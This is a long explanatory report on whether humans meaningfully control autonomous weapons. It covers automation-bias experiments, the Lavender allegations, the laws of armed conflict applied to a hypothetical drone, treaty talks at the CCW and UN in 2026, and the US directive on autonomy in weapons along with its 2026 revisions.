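Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, the chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to have made people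 more willing to defer to it, but that willingness declined among those who knew it best.

The advice was right or wrong at random, so these figures measure how willing people were to change their minds, not how often they made a mistake. The results at the top of the scale are also uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. In the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong answer on the software's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Only about half the trials contained wrong advice, and in those the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

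The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when testing was supposedly still under way (4.6%). This is encouraging, but the study can't show that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The public had taken part three years earlier. The cadets had volunteered for a small amount of course credit and were not in danger or under orders.

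Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust, because it seems to include cases where they kept an answer that the software had just confirmed. Only about half the trials contained correct advice, so the figure would otherwise mean that the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations.

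*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people deferred to a machine far more often. Participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking them as enemy or civilian. They then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of the pictures and decide whether to launch a simulated missile. A robot, which had warned them that it could be wrong, disagreed with them at random. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

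The different tasks may explain much of the gap between the two experiments. The cadets could check the software's advice against a guide to the aircraft's features, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of what they had seen. A supervisor who sees only the machine's conclusion, or the same blurred image, is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. Holbrook and colleagues designed their task to make the stakes feel serious, not to reproduce military procedure, so the 58.3% is not an error rate for drone crews.

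Expertise also seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Those four studies all used experts doing tasks suited to their work, and studies that found bias under similar conditions had much weaker evidence of it.

However, experiments like these may make supervision look easier than it is. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, and half the advice was wrong, so they had frequent reasons to stay alert. An operator who approves 50 recommendations per shift from software that errs once in 1,000 would encounter an error about once every 20 shifts. Improving the machine can also make its supervisor less likely to catch the remaining errors. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently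 accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

### Lavender

The best-known allegation that human approval became a formality concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that proposed people in Gaza as targets. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published an investigation of the system (summarised in Fortune, 2024). It relied on six Israeli intelligence officials, according to GZERO Media's *Israel's Lavender*. One source said people often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was a man (extract in Longreads' *Lavender*, 2024).

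Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* reports that, according to the investigation, officers also did not have to examine the underlying intelligence, although the army knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. At that rate, a list of 1,000 people would contain about 100 errors. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the list in under six hours. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a man wrongly identified as a fighter.

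The Israeli military rejects this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing information and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues say the claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

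The 20-second figure came from one source describing their own practice, not from a measured average. It also proves little by itself, because an officer who had already studied a file might need only a few seconds to confirm a decision. It matters more whether the officer had independent evidence and could refuse without being punished. If commanders accepted a high error rate in advance, slower approval under the same rules might not have prevented many mistakes.

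### When supervision is more than a formality

People can catch errors that a machine has no data to detect. The board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly if they had had a better picture of the surrounding air traffic. A supervisor therefore adds most when they have information from sources other than the machine's own sensors.

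*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that the phrase "in the loop" conveys little about what a person can do. It distinguishes an information loop, which keeps someone aware of events, from a control loop, which lets someone change them. An operator who can stop a drone but sees only a green light has control without enough information to use it well.

How much a supervisor adds also depends on how many machines they oversee. *FleetScape* (2026) tested an interface for supervising drones in a seven-minute simulated building inspection. Its measurements suggested an upper limit of 10.6 drones per person when the drones work reliably, but its developers considered 5 to 10 more realistic. They expected the limit to be lower in real use, where video can fail and mistakes have worse consequences. The test did not involve combat or long shifts.

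A fighter pilot directing armed drones would have even less attention to spare. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot choosing quickly from a list of targets could overlook a civilian aircraft that the software had wrongly marked as hostile. Slowing the list would give the pilot time to check the targets, but might be impossible when missiles are approaching. Hawley accepts that defence against a large missile attack must be highly automated, because the attack could overwhelm human operators.

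### Would machines make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers?

People also make fatal mistakes, sometimes by rejecting correct information. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided it was not.

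Similar misidentifications still happen. In *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, Toropin (2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, and that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es in March. In December 2024, a US Navy ship mistook one of its own jets for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. People were responsible for these weapons, but modern air defence relies heavily on automation, so the incidents don't measure human error alone.

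The argument for machines is that they feel no fear, anger or exhaustion. Zampaglione and colleagues describe how fatigue and distress slow drone pilots' reactions and cause errors, even when the pilots are far from the battlefield. A soldier who sees someone reach into a coat may shoot because waiting could be fatal, whereas an uncrewed vehicle could wait because its owner can accept losing it.

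That advantage depends on the vehicle's orders. A commander who wants to protect an expensive robot may program it to fire early. Many wrongful attacks also come from bad intelligence or permissive rules, and a machine that does not panic would still act on both. A soldier may refuse an order that looks wrong. One soldier's misjudgement also does not automatically spread to others, whereas a software error can affect a whole fleet.

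Machines have outperformed people at some military tasks. In the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment in 2025, the best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable and tactically valid, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. These figures compare the best software with typical human performance, and a tactically valid plan may still endanger civilians. Planning algorithms in other recent Air Force tests made subtle errors (Breaking Defense, 2026).

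To test the broader claim, researchers would have to compare soldiers, machines and supervised machines in the same situations, including ones with civilians, surrendering fighters and an enemy trying to deceive them. They would need to count wrongful attacks and missed threats separately, since a machine that never fired would make no wrongful attacks. The soldiers would have to be tired and under realistic pressure. If soldiers attacked wrongly in 1% of decisions and the machine in 0.5%, researchers would need nearly 5,000 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

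Combat data could then show whether the results held outside the test. Armed forces could run the software alongside human crews without giving it control of a weapon, record what it would have attacked, and compare its choices and the crews' with the findings of later investigations. Investigators would also have to examine cases in which nobody fired and a random sample of strikes that appeared successful, because complaints and known accidents reveal only some of the errors. No armed force appears to have published such a comparison for attacks on people.

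## Does international law require a human decision?

No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class or requires a person to approve every strike. The closest is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the International Committee of the Red Cross counts as autonomous weapons. Armed forces that use other autonomous weapons must follow international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which limits whom and what they may attack and how. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2019 that this law covers autonomous weapons, but they disagree about how much human judgement it requires, and when.

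Many of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, China and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not, but most lawyers think the protocol's main rules on attacks bind every state as customary law. Customary law comes from what states consistently do and accept as binding.

### One drone in a desert and in a town

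Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a square 10 kilometres wide for one hour and dive into any armoured vehicle its camera recognises. The drone has no radio link, so nobody can approve or stop the strike. The square might be open desert that scouts have watched for two days, or it might cover a town where thousands of civilians still live.

In the ICRC's view, the attack begins when the commander activates the drone, because that is the last time anyone can judge whether the attack is lawful. So before launch, the commander would have to be satisfied that any strike the drone might make, anywhere in the square and at any time in the hour, would be lawful. Lawyers disagree about the ICRC's view, and about whether a weapon that strikes several times carries out one attack or several.

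### Distinction

Under the duty of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank makes that contribution by its nature. Other objects do so by their location (a hill), their purpose (a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross) or their use (a hotel where soldiers are staying).

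An enemy tank is a military objective in both the town and the desert, but the town has more civilian vehicles that the drone could mistake for one. Suppose the software mistakes 1 in 100 civilian lorries for an armoured vehicle, and each flight lasts an hour. If one lorry crosses the desert square every ten hours, the drone will make that mistake about once in 1,000 flights. If it passes over 200 lorries in the town, it will average two such mistakes per flight, and may well hit a lorry before it finds a tank.

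The law sets no acceptable error rate, but it prohibits indiscriminate attacks, those liable to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. The ICRC gives the example of activating a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. On this reasoning, the mission over the town would be unlawful even if the drone happened to hit a tank.

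A broader order would cause problems in the desert too. If the commander told the drone to attack lorries carrying soldiers, the lorries would be military targets only because of how they were being used and, like the bus in the ICRC's example, might have returned to civilian use before the strike. Additional Protocol I also requires an attacker who is in doubt about a normally civilian object to presume that it is civilian. Software can apply that presumption only if its developers have given it a way to represent uncertainty about a vehicle's use.

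### Proportionality

Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. The attacker judges this beforehand from the information reasonably available, so the attack's legality depends on the harm the attacker should have expected, even if the actual harm is greater or smaller. There is no agreed formula for weighing a military advantage, such as destroying a tank, against civilian deaths.

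In the watched desert, the expected civilian harm is close to zero wherever the drone finds the tank. In the town, the tank could be on an empty football pitch or outside a clinic, and the commander doesn't know which. An average for the whole town is of little use, because the drone might strike the tank outside the clinic, and that strike must be lawful too. The commander also has to count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as the loss of clean water if the explosion breaks a water main.

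The military advantage of destroying a target also varies. It is greater for a tank that is about to attack than for one that has broken down, but a drone that matches shapes would treat the two alike.

Several NATO members, including the United States and Britain, assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole", which could make it easier to justify a strike that looks excessive on its own. The ICRC accepts this for related strikes, such as those by loitering weapons against the radars of one air defence system, but would not accept it for unrelated strikes during the same flight. If the drone could attack five times and found five tanks from different units scattered across the town, the commander would have to be able to justify each strike separately.

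### Precaution

Commanders must take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must verify targets, choose suitable weapons, warn civilians where circumstances allow, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, given both military and humanitarian considerations.

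For the desert mission, the commander could check the latest scouting pictures just before launch, shorten the search and set the drone to disarm itself at the end. The same steps would help in the town, but the choice of weapon matters more there. If a piloted drone on a fibre-optic cable could do the job, the law might require the commander to use it, because the pilot could turn it away from a bus. The ICRC argues that an attacker cannot blame an autonomous weapon's limits for a missing precaution if another available weapon would have made that precaution possible. Where only autonomous weapons are available, the attacker may have to choose one that a person can stop.

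If heavy jamming made every piloted weapon useless, the commander would no longer have to choose one, because using one would not be feasible. The duties of distinction and proportionality would still apply, though, and could leave no lawful way to attack that day.

### Soldiers who surrender or are wounded

The law also protects soldiers who are out of the fight because they are surrendering, unconscious, wounded or sick. The drone in the example searches for vehicles, but vehicles usually have people in them. A crew might climb out of a tank and stand beside it with their hands up. The tank would still be a military objective, and a drone that recognises only tanks would continue its attack, but a person watching would know that the attack might kill soldiers who had surrendered.

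Even people can find a surrender hard to interpret. According to the ICRC, some states, including Belgium and France, treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle makes some of the same movements as one about to raise it. In the town, the drone might also meet an armoured ambulance, which the law protects but which could look much like a troop carrier.

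Artillery is lawful even though crews firing at a position beyond the horizon cannot see a white flag. Additional Protocol I protects a soldier whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as being out of the fight. An army could therefore argue that it has done nothing wrong if nobody was in a position to notice that a soldier had surrendered or been injured. The ICRC responds partly by pointing to scale. Sending swarms of weapons against people, with no ability to recognise surrender or injury, would be likely to hit many soldiers who were already defenceless, and the ICRC says this could violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. It finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

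### The review of new weapons

Long before any attack, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewers must consider how the armed force would normally expect to use the weapon. If developers had tested a drone only in open country, the reviewers could approve it for the desert and forbid its use in towns.

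They would also have to ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody could aim it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC thinks this is likely true of a weapon whose behaviour keeps changing through machine learning during an attack, and of some complex swarms. Most target recognition software would not change in this way because its settings stay fixed in flight.

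The ICRC says that users must be able to understand, predict and explain what a weapon does. How many weapons this rules out depends on what "explain" means. Nobody can fully trace why a large neural network labelled one group of pixels a tank, so a strict reading could exclude almost every weapon with modern vision software. A looser reading would require only that users know what kinds of object trigger the weapon, how often it errs in given conditions and what makes it fail.

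A change that affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets requires a new review. This is a heavy burden when developers update a drone's software every two weeks, and an armed force under pressure may be tempted to call each update minor. Article 36 also leaves the review to the state that wants the weapon and does not oblige it to publish the result, so two states could review the same drone and reach opposite conclusions without either knowing.

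### Must a person judge each attack?

The US Department of Defense's manual on the law of war says that the rules impose obligations on persons, not on weapons. The ICRC, on the other side of the main legal argument, says much the same. The two sides disagree about how specific a person's judgement has to be.

One side holds that a human must judge each attack separately, because its legality depends on facts that change from minute to minute. On this view, someone who knows only that a drone will hit some armoured vehicle somewhere in the town within the hour cannot compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage of that particular attack, as the law requires.

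The ICRC bases its position on this argument but does not insist that a person approve every strike. It recognises that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and with a person supervising. If the user cannot intervene, it wants the weapon to reliably destroy or disable itself and to stop working once it no longer serves a military purpose. Even the ICRC might accept the desert mission if the weapon had those features.

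The other side holds that a commander can meet the legal duties when choosing the weapon, the area and the time. Türkiye stated a version of this view on the last day of the expert talks in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

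Existing treaties partly support this side. The CCW's 1996 rules on landmines allow certain mines if the army that lays them fences and monitors the area or limits how long they stay active. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons that release fewer than ten small munitions if, among other conditions, each munition can detect and attack a single object and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. In both cases, states accepted that a sensor could trigger an explosion as long as people had limited the circumstances beforehand.

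Landmines are an awkward precedent, however. States restricted them in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but a year later a large majority decided that the restrictions did not protect civilians enough from anti-personnel mines and banned those mines.

The ICRC argues that instructions issued in advance cannot be enough by themselves, because the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after launch. A supporter of the second view could reply that this duty applies only when the problem becomes apparent and someone can feasibly act on it. Crews have long fired missiles they could not recall. But a missile launched at a known building usually arrives within minutes or hours at a place somebody has studied, whereas the drone might hit any of a hundred places.

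In the desert, the two views give nearly the same result. In the town, the second view could justify using the weapon for ten minutes over one street that a scout drone is filming, but it is hard to see how any commander could know enough about every possible strike during an hour over the whole town. The two views differ most in practice in places between these extremes, such as the supply roads in occupied Ukraine that both military and civilian lorries use.

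### Who answers for an unlawful strike?

Suppose the drone destroys a bus in the town. The commander ordered an attack on armoured vehicles, the developers tested the software in open country, an official approved it, and a technician loaded the wrong version. Each contributed to the deaths, but perhaps none intended or expected an attack on a bus.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it would be unfair to blame any person for the actions of a sufficiently autonomous weapon, since nobody controlled or could predict them, and pointless to punish the machine. This problem is often called the responsibility gap. Human Rights Watch has also warned of accountability gaps, according to the legal news site Jurist. Criminal law makes the problem worse because it usually requires a guilty state of mind. The International Criminal Court generally requires proof of intent and knowledge,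 not just carelessness.

One reply is that the commander who activated the weapon made a decision and can be held responsible for it. If the commander knew that buses would probably set off the drone, the defence that the software chose the target would be weak. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. That standard would make prosecution easier than the International Criminal Court's general rule does. Responsibility can also depend largely on who chose the weapon's destination. A prosecutor investigating the strike near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, for example, could start with whoever sent the drone there.

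The legal doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish those crimes. A drone cannot be a subordinate or commit a crime, so the doctrine could apply to a general who let crews keep sending drones into towns after reports of burning buses only if the crews themselves had committed a crime.

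Under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no court can identify a guilty individual. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, no member of the crew faced a court martial, but in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. But the families waited almost eight years, and many victims of war have no court in which they can sue a foreign state.

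The Vincennes case also shows that the gap is not unique to autonomous weapons, since people were in charge of the ship. Autonomy tends to widen it by spreading decisions among more people and leaving fewer records. A state could narrow it by making one named person responsible for each launch and keeping the records that investigators would need.

### What the Red Cross and governments want

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the operators cannot adequately predict and those that directly target people, according to Al-Monitor (2026). In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) calls its approach "two-tier", with prohibitions for these weapons and restrictions for other autonomous weapons. The restrictions would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, limit how long, how widely and how often the weapons could strike, keep them away from civilians, and require effective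 supervision.

Under these rules the desert drone might be legal if someone could supervise it and switch it off, but it would be illegal in the town, even if it was targeting a tank. A weapon that searched for one commander's face would be illegal everywhere. The ICRC's objection to weapons that target people extends beyond war, because it fears that police forces, criminals or armed groups would acquire them.

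Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding treaty and wanted to finish negotiating it within a year. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states the following August. The coalition's broader count in November, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, includes states that were only open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

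The United States has its own policy on human judgement in the use of force, but internationally it preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, Jurist reports. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It also wanted any discussion to take place within the CCW, where it has a veto, and to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

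China has proposed a narrow ban. In a 2022 paper for the CCW talks, it described "unacceptable" weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in their effects and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five characteristics, the ban would cover almost nothing that exists. It would not cover the drone in the example, because the drone's software does not learn in flight.

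Ukraine has been cautious, abstaining in the committee vote on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. Its forces face constant jamming, an obvious reason not to give up such weapons while Russia is developing them.

### The draft of September 2026

The CCW expert group spent three years on a set of "elements" that a future agreement might contain, such as a definition, prohibitions and rules on testing. Its chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted them by consensus on September 4, 2026 (United Nations transcript). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday, September 5, probably because the talks ran past midnight. On Friday evening the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", which lets diplomats finish late without formally missing a deadline.

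The chair also recorded that the group understood the definition to depend on what a weapon can do, whatever its purpose. Like the US directive, the definition distinguishes between a particular group of targets that people have selected and a class of target, so it would cover the drone looking for armoured vehicles.

In the transcript of the September 3 session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that he deleted a whole paragraph to reach consensus. Some states rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already existed. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text as a basis for further work. Switzerland called the text a "possible landing zone" and warned against weakening it further. France reminded the others that the group had no mandate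 to negotiate a treaty.

In its August working paper, the ICRC had called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations because it required human judgement and control, realistic testing and weapons with predictable effects. But the draft did not ban weapons that target people, and the group had dropped an earlier rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. These two safeguards would do the most to settle the case of the town, since without them a state could still argue that its commanders had chosen the area and time carefully enough.

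### The votes in the UN General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can veto its resolutions. It backed international work on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and by 166 to 3 in 2024. In 2025 it adopted resolution 80/57, which called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". At the committee stage, 156 states voted for the resolution and 5, including the United States and Russia, voted against it.

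These resolutions do not bind states, and the few states that oppose them include some of the largest producers of the weapons.

### The review conference of November 2026

The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva from November 16 to 21 to decide what to do with the elements. Under the convention's consensus rule, any one of them could block a decision. Løvold (2026), a critic of the outcome, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported the faster one-year timetable.

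The proposal weakened over the week. By Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. Overnight the protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts.

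At about two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The conference ended just before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

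Accounts differ on who was to blame. The Guardian's report attributes the collapse to Russian objections, while Løvold and Jurist also hold the United States responsible. Both can be right, because Russia refused the word "negotiate" on the last night, but the majority had already given up a firm commitment to a protocol in an attempt to satisfy both countries.

The expert group's previous mandate, quoted in a United Nations document (2025), was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument. Under the final decision, the group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, so its task has moved from listing what an agreement might contain to drafting one. Jurist, citing the draft final document, reports that the group will then recommend whether to adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. It is still undecided whether the agreement will be legally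 binding.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a press release that Ziegler (2026) reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The Swiss description is fair as to procedure, since the group could not have started drafting an agreement before. It is harder to defend as a forecast, because Russia or the United States can still block a binding result in 2028, and neither has signalled a change in position.

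Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to look outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this when they negotiated the treaties of 1997 and 2008, without needing every state's consent. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could forbid its members to send the drone over the town, but it would not bind a state that refused to join. Members can also leave. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were withdrawing from the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia.

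## Do national rules and company policies keep a human in control?

Treaty talks will continue until at least 2028, so for now each government decides how much human control its weapons need. Some companies that supply military software add their own limits. The United States has published the most detailed national rule. That rule does not require a person to approve each strike, and in June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it.

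### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 is an internal order that applies to the whole Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The central rule of its latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. For example, a crew might let a ship's gun fire at missiles by itself but have to approve each shot at a small boat.

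Other requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Its controls must show a trained operator which actions the machine will take, which are left to the person, and how to switch functions on and off. A drone with no radio link could still meet the rule on time and area by disarming itself after an hour, even though nobody could supervise it until then.

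Testers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. If developers change the software after the main operational tests, they must check that its safety features still work. Before troops receive the weapon, developers must also show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct mistakes discovered later.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for minimising failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. One senior official is responsible for overseeing minimum standards for reliability, and the directive leaves the numbers to that process.

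### Two senior reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For most programmes, formal development starts after the preliminary design review. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and that there is a test plan and a preliminary legal review. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and the tests, the operators' training and the full legal review must be complete.

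Fielding a weapon means making it available for operational use, not for tests, exercises or experiments. A unit could therefore try an autonomous drone in an exercise without the second approval, but it would need that approval to send the drone into combat, even if the drone were called a prototype.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, though not from the ordinary legal and testing rules.

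| Exempt weapon | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | A drone that dives into the vehicle its operator chose |
| Supervised, defending a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack | The Phalanx gun |
| Supervised, defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels | A gun that protects a drone boat from incoming drones |
| Non-lethal and non-kinetic (without physical impact), used against equipment | A jammer that picks out and disables drones |

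The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only those that target equipment. A sentry gun that chose and shot people would need the senior reviews even if a soldier supervised it, as would a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Commanders also need the same approvals to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but its operator makes the final decision. Switching such a drone to autonomous attacks should therefore require more than a local commander's order.

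The directive requires a new review of an approved weapon if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change "substantially". It doesn't define that word, so developers have some freedom to decide which updates need a review.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) lists this among the directive's significant loopholes. The waiver lifts the need for senior approval but not the requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment. However, it removes a check by the officials best placed to stop a weapon that fails to meet those requirements. Under a law for the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon must notify Congress of each waiver.

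Outsiders can't tell how well the reviews work. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. Developers may not have proposed any such weapon in the policy's first seven years, or every proposal may have qualified for an exemption. When DefenseScoop (2023), a defence news site, asked about specific weapons, the Pentagon declined to comment. Another law now entitles Congress to a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

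### The belief that a human must be in the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the US Defense Department's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, though many people believe the policy requires one. The phrase never appeared in earlier versions either, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the policy does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to news reports.

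In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This misstates the directive, though it is closer to the truth about how the United States uses offensive weapons in practice. Just Security knew of no reports in July 2026 that the country had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, although the department has not directly denied doing so. The official's statement is inaccurate about defensive weapons even in practice, since the Patriot and the Phalanx can both fire without anyone approving the shot.

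A practice of keeping a human in control can change without a new rule. Senior officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Just Security reports that one project, Whiplash, is working on autonomous armed jet skis and could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon.

### What changed in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" fighting force and ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The strategy did not amend Directive 3000.09, but it stopped suppliers from setting stricter limits than the law and the department's own policies.

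On June 5, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and its call to adapt commercial or open-source AI. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves.

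Gallego sent his letter on June 12 and asked for answers to six questions within two weeks. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the department had considered that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or civilians so that the host country would expel American forces. When NOTUS interviewed him the following week, he had received no reply.

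Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. But he thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law.

The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline, so there is no public basis for saying what a revision would change. The department must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, so some members of Congress may learn of a new version before the public does.

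#### The Senate's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on June 10. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's enthusiasm for autonomous weapons but wanted to put much of the existing directive into law. If this passed, the Pentagon could no longer drop the directive's reviews by senior officials by rewriting the directive.

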